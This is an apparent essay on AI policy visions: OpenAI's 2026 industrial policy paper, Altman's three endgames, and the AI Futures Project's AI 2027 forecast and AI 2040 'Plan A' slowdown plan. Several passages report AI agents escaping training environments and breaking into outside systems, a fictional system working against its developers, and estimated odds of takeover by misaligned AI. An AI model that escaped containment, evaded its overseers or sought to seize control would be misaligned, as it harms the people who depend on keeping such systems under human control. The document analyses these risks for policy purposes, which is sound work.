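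Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that superintelligence "does not currently exist". That caution was fair in April, but AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics, and the prediction that it will surpass the best people looks much stronger. The separate assumption about prosperity remains largely untested, because settling these problems does not in itself raise wages.

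Some of the proposals would make sense even if OpenAI is wrong about the pace of AI progress. The automatic safety net would cost little if few people lost their jobs, and a wealth fund would pay out less if AI produced smaller returns than expected. Grid expansion is riskier because the money is spent up front.

OpenAI left open how to fill the wealth fund. Gardels recalls that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of the market value of companies above a certain size, payable in shares. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in April, so if the tax applied to it, it would pay about $21 billion in shares in the first year.

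### What came of the paper

OpenAI invited comments by email, offered research grants and opened a workshop in Washington for discussions. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox, according to *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper. On 17 August it named 14 winning projects in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). They share $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The projects last six months and will report in 2027.

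Several of the projects would turn a slogan into something legislators could use. The Tax Foundation will assess ways of raising revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance", which pays out when a whole occupation changes, and identify the laws it would need. The Institute for Security and Technology will define signs that an AI system is modifying itself uncontrollably and specify who should respond. No project tests a four-day week or sets up the network of auditors that OpenAI proposed.

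A commission led by the American Enterprise Institute and Urban will write scenarios of low, moderate and high disruption to jobs, and link measurable signs of disruption to sets of policies. Another winner, the Windfall Trust, will run working groups that study taxes, welfare and jobs under different AI scenarios. So OpenAI's vision has led to funding for some small-scale exploratory work rather than crowding it out.

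There is no sign yet that the paper changed any law. OpenAI did not mention a bill when it announced the grants, and the projects have not produced results a legislature could use. Some of the safety proposals resemble later measures. In the September Accord, OpenAI and five other companies accepted outside auditing, and the White House task force is working on procedures for reporting hacks and rogue models. But the paper may not have prompted these measures, since AI agents had broken into outside systems in the meantime and Anthropic had been asking for government testing since 2025. The wealth fund and the tax changes, which had no such emergency behind them, remain proposals.

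### Advertisement or agenda?

Two days after the paper came out, Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, described it as marketing copy presented as policy. For example, OpenAI wanted policymakers to help workers start businesses that use AI but gave state and federal government no role, which Salvaggio calls a product pitch. The "Right to AI" could mean public subsidies for access to products like OpenAI's, and grid expansion would serve the company's data centres.

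Salvaggio also compares the paper with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill would have required incident reports and outside audits of frontier models, and set up a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI's paper includes close equivalents of all three. Yet OpenAI lobbied Governor Newsom to veto the bill, which he did. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected to a single state making such rules, or to the bill's details.

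Salvaggio objects that the wealth fund would in effect enrol every citizen in a mutual fund for generative AI. This could plausibly lead to lock-in, because voters who received a yearly payment from AI profits would have a reason to oppose rules that cut those profits. Supporters could reply that voters already depend on the industry through their pensions and jobs, and that most of them now get little of the gain. According to Gardels, the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares.

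The critics Goldman interviewed or quoted were divided. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued that such large social changes will not happen without hard political work, and that the paper therefore serves as "cover for regulatory nihilism". Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said that most of the ideas had already come up in the Senate's AI forums of 2023 and 2024, and that the paper gave no mechanism for carrying them out. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its proposals on audits and incident reports. But he noted that Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

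All this is good evidence that OpenAI and its leaders have resisted binding rules, but it is not evidence that the paper delayed any. The California veto came well before the paper, and the campaign against Bores did not depend on it. Showing that the paper caused a delay would require finding legislators who put off a bill because OpenAI had promised something better.

The best defence of the paper starts from how little governments had offered. Gardels thinks it is more visionary and comprehensive than anything American politicians had produced, and wants them to adopt its ideas and adapt them to the general interest. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI was right that governments were behind, but also had the most to gain from the conversation. Several of the proposals would cost the company or its investors money, which is rare in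 an advertisement. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* adds that lawmakers can hold OpenAI to the values it has claimed, much as critics later held Anthropic to its warnings.

Leicht's argument holds against most of this, because a company loses nothing by proposing a tax that Congress will not pass. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI will put political effort into the costly proposals. Leicht suggested using the industry's lobbying and campaign money to support them. The grants partly answer Feliz, since they pay people to design mechanisms, but they don't address Leicht's point.

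### Four futures for two countries

In the winter of 2025–26, OpenAI's newsletter published *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, a short piece by Sam Brannen of the company's Intelligence and Investigations team. Brannen assumed that only two countries can build AI at scale, and chose computing power and the spread of AI use as the two drivers for the next two years. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* shows how these drivers form the axes of a grid of four futures.

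| Scenario | American computing power | American adoption and diffusion | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| America's AI Century | High | High | America solves its shortages of power and infrastructure and takes a commanding lead |
| The US Standard | Low | High | American building slows, but trust, innovation and alliances keep American companies ahead |
| China's AI+ World | High | Low | Chinese AI wins over more and more countries on cost, customisation and scale |
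| Global AI with Chinese Characteristics | Low | Low | Export controls ease, China makes technical breakthroughs and the American economy slows |

The piece has most of the features of exploratory scenarios. It gives the two futures led by China as much space as the two led by America, and it assigns no likelihoods. Brannen also names three indicators of which future is approaching: China's progress on chips and computing, market shares by country, and adoption within the two countries.

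But OpenAI clearly prefers the futures in which America leads. Both axes measure how well the United States is doing, and Brannen concludes that it has "a clear path to sustained global AI leadership" but should not underestimate China. A set of four futures cannot show that a path is clear, particularly when half of them end with China ahead. OpenAI also has a stake in the result. In Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*, OpenAI's head of global affairs spoke of a "zero-sum game" in which about $175 billion of infrastructure money would go to projects backed by either America or China.

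The choice of axes shaped the set of scenarios more than the stories did. Every scenario is defined by who leads, so none includes a serious accident, an agreement between the two countries or AI that its developers cannot control. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened well within the two-year period but did not fit anywhere on the grid. The axes are also not very independent, because a country short of computing power will struggle to serve customers abroad. The same grid could support the opposite preference. A blogger who republished the piece from a Chinese perspective considered China's AI+ World the most likely future, at 40%, and the soundest one for China to pursue.

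Anthropic departs much further from the exploratory form. It has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead in AI and one in which China is close behind. It states that policymakers can achieve the first by tightening controls on chips, stopping Chinese labs from copying American models and spreading AI faster among democracies. Together the scenarios present a normative vision and a warning, whereas Brannen did not ask for any particular law.

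### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026 Altman gave OpenAI's employees a choice of futures that had much more to do with control. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had told them of three proposals, discussed in the industry, for developing AI safely:

1. An international agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, enforces safety standards on frontier labs everywhere.
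2. The leading labs merge or pool their work in a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which supplies new models to the countries taking part. Altman called this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, who had suggested it about ten years earlier.
3. One company is first to build AI that improves itself, becomes rich enough to take computing power away from everyone else, and "melts" its rivals' chips. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan" after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

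Altman favoured the international agency, which he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had proposed in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). He said of the single-company outcome, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). The fullest account, 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, relies on two people familiar with the talk and adds that he included that outcome only for completeness. Some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to people there.

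The reporting is second-hand but detailed enough to show that Altman had ranked these scenarios as options for OpenAI to pursue or resist. He said the company would have to decide within a year which one to push for. He also admitted that an agency or a merger would need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime. His list left out both the situation that existed in October, with several labs competing under voluntary promises, and a future in which nobody builds superintelligence.

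Altman came close to adding that future on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their statement that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In April OpenAI had treated the transition as something to prepare for, but by November it accepted, at least on paper, that people could refuse it.

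The proposal lacks the details needed to enforce it. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A lab could know its model's perplexity exactly without knowing whether its monitoring works.

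OpenAI can point to one sacrifice, a suspension in September of work on its strongest models, including tests. According to a company statement relayed by Constantin, it did this because an agent had escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI is also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with Google and Anthropic. The authority is due by early 2027 and would support independent evaluators inside each lab. 龙 reports that those involved still disagree on whether it should run safety tests itself. Unlike the agency Altman said he favoured, it is an arrangement among three American companies.

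### The Strategic Futures team

OpenAI had already appointed a chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, when it set up a small Strategic Futures team in 2026. Dean Ball, the main drafter of America's AI Action Plan, launched the team's blog on 20 August with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He asks how a free society should change so that people keep their rights and agency once AI transforms the economy, and regards concentrated power as the largest long-run risk.

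Ball argues that rulers throughout history have depended on soldiers, police and officials willing to obey, and on workers willing to pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres can supply the revenue, a government may no longer need its people's cooperation. Elections could continue while voters lost their bargaining power. Ball wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the others, but he does not conclude that everyone should have unrestricted AI, because then any malicious person could harm thousands. He favours rules that let people use AI anonymously in many settings but trace high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation.

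This is in tension with the April paper. A public wealth fund would have the state invest in AI and pay citizens from the returns, a step towards the government Ball worries about, which gets its income from machines and hands money to its people. It would matter a great deal whether citizens owned their shares outright or received payments that a government could stop. OpenAI has not settled that, though one of its grants will compare models of ownership, including social wealth funds.

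Ball is the clearest case of one person writing a vision for a government and then for a lab. OpenAI had also put its own ideas to the government. In March 2025 it responded to the consultation on the Action Plan by arguing for more investment in AI, on the ground that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. The final plan favoured data centres and power plants, but Trump had wanted those since January.

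None of this shows that OpenAI wrote government policy or that the government's vision now guides OpenAI. Ball's post does not mention the Action Plan and has a note at the top that the views are his own. In 2025 he helped officials describe how the American state could dominate through AI, whereas in the 2026 post he worries mainly about states that AI makes too strong. Both texts favor light rules, since Ball wants collective action to be "as narrow and modest as possible", but he may have held that view before either job. Drafts, meeting records or matching passages would be better evidence of influence than a change of employer.

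## AI 2027 and AI 2040, a forecast and a plan by the same group

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published AI 2027, a story about how superintelligence might arrive, as a forecast. In July 2026 it published AI 2040, a story about how governments could delay superintelligence by ten years, as a recommendation. Much the same people wrote both, in the same year-by-year form, so the pair is the closest thing this field has to a controlled comparison of a predictive scenario with a normative vision.

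Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and left in 2024 over safety concerns. In a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

### How the group wrote the forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) state that "our goal is predictive accuracy" and that the story is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and then describing what they thought most likely to happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more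 engaging.

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates AI research in 2027 while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Research then speeds up enough to produce superintelligence within about a year. Late in 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is working against them, and the story splits in two. The group first wrote an ending in which America keeps racing and the AI kills everyone. They then added a more hopeful ending, from roughly the same premises, in which OpenBrain slows down and humans keep control, though only a very small group of them.

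AI 2027 is a forecast with two endings, not a set of exploratory scenarios. The group reached the race ending by choosing the next step they thought most likely each time. They wrote the slowdown ending to show how things could go better, so it is the only part of the forecast they chose partly for its appeal.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* for a firm date. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that when they published, they had considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the later plan, gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and the others' as ranging from 2031 to 2035, so none of them thought AGI more likely than not by the end of 2027.

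### How the forecast has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February, checked the part of the story set in 2025. It calculated a pace for each number, where 1 means reality kept up with the story and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. On average, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July after adding newer data, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August.

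The average combines some very different results. The group expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, a little more than the $18 billion they had predicted. They expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but Hamamoto reports that the gap was closer to 0 to 2 months. Progress on the length of coding tasks AI can complete was 4% ahead of the group's central model but a third behind the curve they had published, which contained an error.

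Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which matters most for the ones without numbers. They judged most of these to be on pace, sometimes because a passage was right in spirit. They were stricter with the numerical predictions. Averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they used the lower figure because they thought it was a better indicator.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the story's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026 the group was forecasting when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

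Some critics had already dismissed the forecast. After Kokotajlo moved his estimate to a later date, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term and that America had built its policy around a fantasy. He had earlier called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Marcus is right that no detailed story is likely to come true exactly as written, and the group call theirs one of many possible futures. But his own forecast now looks weaker than the group's. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview from July 2026, report that Kokotajlo gave even odds of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028, before Trump's term ends.

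In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI from several kinds of forecaster. The general public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting world events, did worst, and both groups expected too little progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of what they had reached by September.

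AI 2027 erred in the same direction as the company heads. This weakens a common reason for ignoring both, that people who talk about imminent superintelligence have something to sell or a story to tell. The company heads did have something to sell, and they were still closer than forecasters with no stake in the result. But unusually fast AI progress in those 18 months helped them, as it would any bold forecaster, and company heads, unlike Kokotajlo's group, can raise and spend the money that makes their own forecasts come true.

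### What stayed the same in the second story

Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked on both AI 2027 and AI 2040. Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined for AI 2040, and Alexander rewrote parts of it. Larsen, who started AI 2040, had the final say on its content. The basic beliefs are the same in both stories. Companies automate AI research, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, and a race between companies and countries ends badly unless someone interrupts it.

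| | AI 2027 | AI 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | What is most likely to happen? | What should governments do, and what would follow? |
| Year AI research becomes fully automated if nobody intervenes | 2027 | 2030 |
| How governments behave | As the group expects | America chooses well; other countries pursue their own interests |
| Branches | Two endings | One recommended plan and four alternatives |
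| Length | About 50 pages | 90 pages, plus supplements |

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group was uncertain about timing and wanted its scenarios to cover different years, so the later default year does not mean that the whole group had grown more sceptical. He found 2030 a bit late, while it was Larsen's median estimate.

The comparison is still rough, because by July 2026 AI was far more capable and the group was far better known. Either change could explain a difference in how people received the two stories, even if the switch from forecast to plan had no effect.

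AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it also predicts what would happen if governments carried out the recommended plan. It is therefore a what-if scenario inside a normative vision, like Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI. Its predictions are much harder to grade than those in *AI 2027*, because if governments never adopt the plan, nobody will find out whether they were right.

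### Plan A, worked back from 2040

The group call their recommendation Plan A. The story runs forwards in time, but the reasoning is easier to follow as backcasting. The plan aims to avoid five dangers, which Kokotajlo ranked for Lawfare as loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorism with biological weapons. The future it aims for is a world in 2040 where people have good reason to trust the most advanced AI and many countries share in it.

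For people to trust AI by 2040, researchers need several years to study very capable systems that are still short of superintelligence. To give them that time, every company has to stop at the same level of capability. No company will stop unless it knows its rivals have stopped too, so America and China have to be able to check on each other. They also need an agreement before either has automated AI research.

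| Year | What happens in Plan A | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election | The winner takes office with a policy on superintelligence |
| 2029 | America proposes a deal and China accepts; both declare their chips, admit inspectors and pause the training of new models | Each side is confident that the other hides no more than about 1% of its computing power |
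| 2030 | Training resumes under new rules, with nearly all AI research made public | Outsiders can check the rules, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders |
| 2034 | Each country's new data centres stand where its rival could easily attack them | Neither side gains much by breaking the deal |
| 2035 | Companies pause when AI matches the best human experts in every field | Researchers can use this AI to work out how to align stronger systems |
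| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits | A careful move to superintelligence begins |

The checking is possible because only a few factories can produce the most advanced chips, and the data centres that use them are hard to hide because they are huge and need a lot of power. Inspectors could also tell training from ordinary use. If engineers limited the speed of the connections between chips, a data centre could still answer customers' questions but would be very inefficient at training a new model. Customers' conversations would stay as private as they are now.

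AI 2040's step for 2034 is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy those centres first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Both countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had when the deal began.

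*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why the delay lasts only about a decade. Treaties between rivals tend not to last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had damaged it, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China could also hide a small share of its chips, about 1.5% by Alexander's figure, and the group calculate that China would need more than ten years to turn them into a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system in a university laboratory, and inspections would then be useless.

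### Five plans and their odds

AI 2040 includes futures that the group dislike. At the point in 2029 where America has to choose, they describe four other plans, and each gets a short chapter of its own. The letters come from labels that the group had long used among themselves, as AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* explains. Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if America attempted it from early 2029, and five members of the group estimated how likely each was to happen. Hamamoto gives the figures:

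| Plan | What America does | Years from Automated Coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, verified slowdown | Makes a deal with China that both sides can check | About 6 | 72% | 3–15% |
| B, fight China | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | Slows its own companies by law | About 1.5 | 45% | 8–25% |
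| C, burn the lead | Leaves the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 | 40% | 10–20% |
| D, race | Carries on at nearly full speed | About 1 | 25% | 25–50% |

Plan S, a further option, would have governments halt frontier AI indefinitely. The group are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect such a ban to collapse within a decade or so and to produce less progress on alignment.

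Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but they are more than the British government or the OECD offered with their scenarios. If the table is even roughly right, Plan D is both the most likely future and the most dangerous, and domestic regulation would be a modest improvement that is more likely to happen than a deal with China.

### Reasons for recommending an unlikely plan

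The most hopeful member of the group gives Plan A only a 15% chance. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's reply that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

The group give two main reasons for writing a positive vision. They think the heads of the AI companies are racing because each believes he is a lesser evil than his rivals, and they do not want to endorse a lesser evil that could still end in extinction or dictatorship. They also hope that arguing for something good will help bring it about, writing, "If enough people do likewise, it can happen."

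The second reason is what the group calls "scenario scrutiny". It argues that most AI policy proposals don't hold up when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. Writing the story exposes the missing steps. For example, the group had to work out why China would agree. Its answer is that China has many of the same fears as America and is behind, so it would gain from an enforced tie.

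This test is weaker than a stress test, because a plan passes if it works in just one believable world. The plan could still fail in most of the futures that governments are likely to face. The group partly make up for this with separate papers on hidden data centres and on how the deal might decline.

Alexander's more political reason is that he wants people to treat Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or cut safety rules, he wants voters to ask where the proposal leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. He also follows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change comes in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, a plan with a 3% chance today may be worth writing because a crisis could quickly raise its chances. Alexander still calls AI 2040 "a crazy thing to try releasing".

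### Objections to Plan A

Critics of AI 2027 mostly attacked its dates. Critics of Plan A have attacked its politics, its economics and its safety.

When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the plan on their blog, a reader, Csaba Tóth, objected that they had considered many futures but left out a likely one, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. He argued that the government has the legal tools to do this, and that voters who dislike the companies might reward a candidate who promised it. He also doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

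Kokotajlo has a related regret. In AI 2040 nothing important happens until the deal with China, and he told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation should have come first, since America would find it easier to reach a deal once it had a working version at home. In August the group published AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American law:

1. Pause all improvement of frontier models for a time.
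2. Require companies to use most of their computing power, perhaps 70%, to serve customers, and perhaps 25% for safety research that they publish.
3. Let companies use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
4. Have outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and set a legal maximum.

The group prefer the last option in principle but worry that a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. They also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer algorithms to steal.

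The economic forecasts are the easiest part of Plan A to criticise. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and the government pays every adult a dividend that rises from $45,000 that year to about $1 million in 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubted that any scenario with such growth exists "that isn't really science fantasy", and asked whether people would accept the accompanying collapse in employment. The group say they are unsure of the numbers. If growth were much lower, the dividend would be smaller and the public might tire of the deal sooner, but the argument for countries checking each other's data centres would be the same.

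The researcher Tom Davidson argued that the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, the race would restart with far more computing power. Kokotajlo accepts the point. He guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times as fast. His answer is mutually assured compute destruction, but this would work only if two hostile powers were actually willing to destroy the right buildings and stop there.

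Two of the plan's principles also conflict. The group want progress to be reversible, so they prefer that companies improve AI by building bigger data centres, which governments can switch off, than by finding better algorithms, which nobody can recall once they are out. But they also want companies to publish nearly all their research, including the algorithms. If the deal collapsed, the data centres might be gone, but every country would know how to train the best models with what was left.

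Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, made two objections that apply to the method. He argued that a story fixes its assumptions early and looks more coherent than it should, and that governments could use transparency as a reason to expand their power. The group answered the second objection better than the first. They replied that Plan A spreads power around and does not nationalise any company, that the American government already has strong powers over AI companies, and that transparency would let the public see how the government uses them.

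### Readers in government

AI 2027 reached a far larger audience than its authors had expected. In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times interviewed Kokotajlo at length, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month he interviewed Vice President Vance, who said he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance answered, "I don't know." He worried that China would not pause too, and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

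A very senior official read the forecast within weeks, which is rare for a strategy paper. It is much harder to find a policy that changed as a result. The AI Action Plan came out two months after the interview and barely covers AI that acts against its developer's wishes, the subject of AI 2027. A year later, Vance was visibly alarmed on a call with the heads of the AI companies, according to the newspaper report *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. He was talking about Mythos and similar models, which could find weaknesses in software by themselves, and the small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that might suffer. A working model and a threat to particular places seem to have moved him more than the forecast had, though reading the forecast may have helped him see what the model meant.

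Marcus believes the forecast's influence was large and harmful. He writes that many of its talking points turned up in Washington, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when Kokotajlo moved his estimate to a later date. Krishnan's anger is evidence that people in the White House took the forecast seriously. It also shows the drawback of putting a single year in the title. The group's medians had always been later than 2027, but an official who remembered only the title's date felt misled when the estimate moved, and may have trusted the next warning less.

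AI 2040 has had less time to have an effect than AI 2027, and more things besides the paper could also explain what followed it. About two weeks after it came out, employees of AI companies published their joint letter on slowing automated AI research. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging, but he does not claim to have caused it. AI agents had broken out of their tests that same month, and the employees had their own view of the danger from inside the companies. In August IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that America use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI, which is close to the first step of Plan A. IFP's summary opens with the employees' letter.

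The group then tried to reach officials directly. On 9 September they added a one-page summary for policymakers, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency, and for companies to cut the share of their computing power spent on AI research from about half to about 10%. By then Amodei had also called for pacing, and in November he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, a milder version of the nine-month rule the group had suggested in August. The group may have influenced his proposal, but many people were working on the same problem that summer.

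None of Plan A's main steps has become policy. The White House Accord of September relies on voluntary promises by American companies, and neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.

### Can a story about a race encourage one?

Some readers of AI 2027 complain that it encourages people to race. Their best evidence is Vance's answer, in which he worried that China would get ahead during a pause, even though he had read a story in which racing leads to extinction. The plot could also leave readers believing that America has to win, only more carefully. A Chinese company steals one of OpenBrain's models, and in the more hopeful ending the American government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. Marcus makes a commercial version of the complaint, saying that such forecasts are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic because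 they persuade investors that AGI is near.

The group anticipated this objection in a footnote to AI 2027. They write that some people mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, that they are emphatically not doing so, and that they hope the events they describe never happen. However, a forecast can affect the events it predicts whatever its writers intend.

The dates are a better defence of AI 2027. Trump's order on AI dominance and Vance's speech in Paris both came before it, so it did not start the race or persuade Vance to join. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance said he did not know. That answer could even count in AI 2027's favour, since a vice president who thought only about beating China could have said no. Nobody can tell what Vance would have said if he had not read the story. Experiments that compare people who read a vivid story with people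 who don't are a better way to measure its effect than one interview.

AI 2040 is harder to read as an argument for racing. The group call Plan D, the race, "atrocious", and they present neither country as the villain, since each escalates out of fear that the other will win. But the complaint does apply to Plan B, because the group admit that a government could easily adopt its sabotage of China without the slowdown meant to justify it. That would combine the dangers of the race with an early conflict. They published the plan anyway, along with their estimate that even a sincere attempt at it would be much more likely than Plan A to end in an AI takeover.

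## Do visions move money, attention and consent?

One interview with Vance cannot show how a story about AI affects its readers. Other researchers have studied large numbers of companies, inventors and survey respondents, and their results bear on the claims that visions steer investment, crowd out work on risk and make decisions look justified. None of these researchers set out to test a single document such as America's AI Action Plan, so applying their results to one takes some care.

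### How expectations move money

A company that builds a data centre spends the money before it knows how many customers it will have. The chip maker that expands a factory for it and the utility that builds a power station take the same risk, and each is safer if the others go ahead. In *Imagined Futures*, Beckert (2016) argues that capitalism depends on shared images of the future to overcome this kind of problem. People who hold the same image can commit money and coordinate their decisions without knowing what will happen, even if the image later proves wrong.

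In Beckert's account, a forecast sets off economic activity, but unlike a self-fulfilling prophecy, it may not bring about the outcome it describes. A vision could therefore steer a great deal of money and still be a poor description of the future, so whether it came true doesn't show whether it moved investment.

In *The Macroeconomics of Narratives* (2024), Flynn and Sastry used software to identify optimism and particular topics, including excitement about AI, in American listed companies' investor calls and annual filings. They then tracked each company's later investment and hiring. Optimistic companies invested more and hired faster. *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), also by Flynn and Sastry, puts the hiring difference at 2.6 percentage points over a year, compared with similar but pessimistic companies.

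Companies whose managers sounded optimistic did not go on to earn higher profits or share returns, and their own forecasts had been too optimistic. This suggests that the managers weren't simply anticipating good news. Optimism also spread between direct competitors, and it had an especially large effect when it started at a big company. Flynn and Sastry estimate that contagious stories of this sort explain about a fifth of the ups and downs in American output since 1995.

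This is the strongest evidence that stories move money on their own, but the stories are the ones managers told their investors. A manager may well have picked up enthusiasm for AI from a government strategy or an essay by Altman, but Flynn and Sastry do not trace the optimism to any document.

### What government policies changed

*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, offers evidence more closely related to AI strategy documents. It follows people who filed AI patents in 42 countries before and after their governments adopted AI policies, and compares them with inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one or never did. After a policy was adopted, inventors filed more patents that had little in common with other AI patents of the time. They also fell behind the comparison group in patents filed and in citations by other inventors, and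 took about three years to catch up. Liu and colleagues conclude that governments were paying for risky work that companies would have avoided.

The claim about investment needs this kind of comparison, but the policies came with grants, fellowships and computing centres, so the money alone could explain the effect. Liu and colleagues also measured patents, which are a result of investment, rather than investment itself. They found that patents became less similar, which fits poorly with the idea that visions coordinate people, since inventors following the same official path might be expected to file more similar ones. Many European countries relied more on guidance and regulation, so their policies most resemble a vision without much money behind it, and both originality and output fell there.

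Announcements of private money are also hard to interpret. Tech Policy Press' *Private Investors Are Steering Europe's AI Race* questions whether the €150 billion that international investors pledged to Europe over five years was new. Venture funding for European AI companies had already risen from just over $10 billion in 2024 to around $17.5 billion in 2025, so some of the pledged money was probably already coming. It is similarly unclear how much of the £14 billion that British ministers announced alongside their growth plan was new. In China, private venture funds often invested in a company after state funds did, but they were following the state's money rather than its vision.

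### The spending of 2025 and 2026

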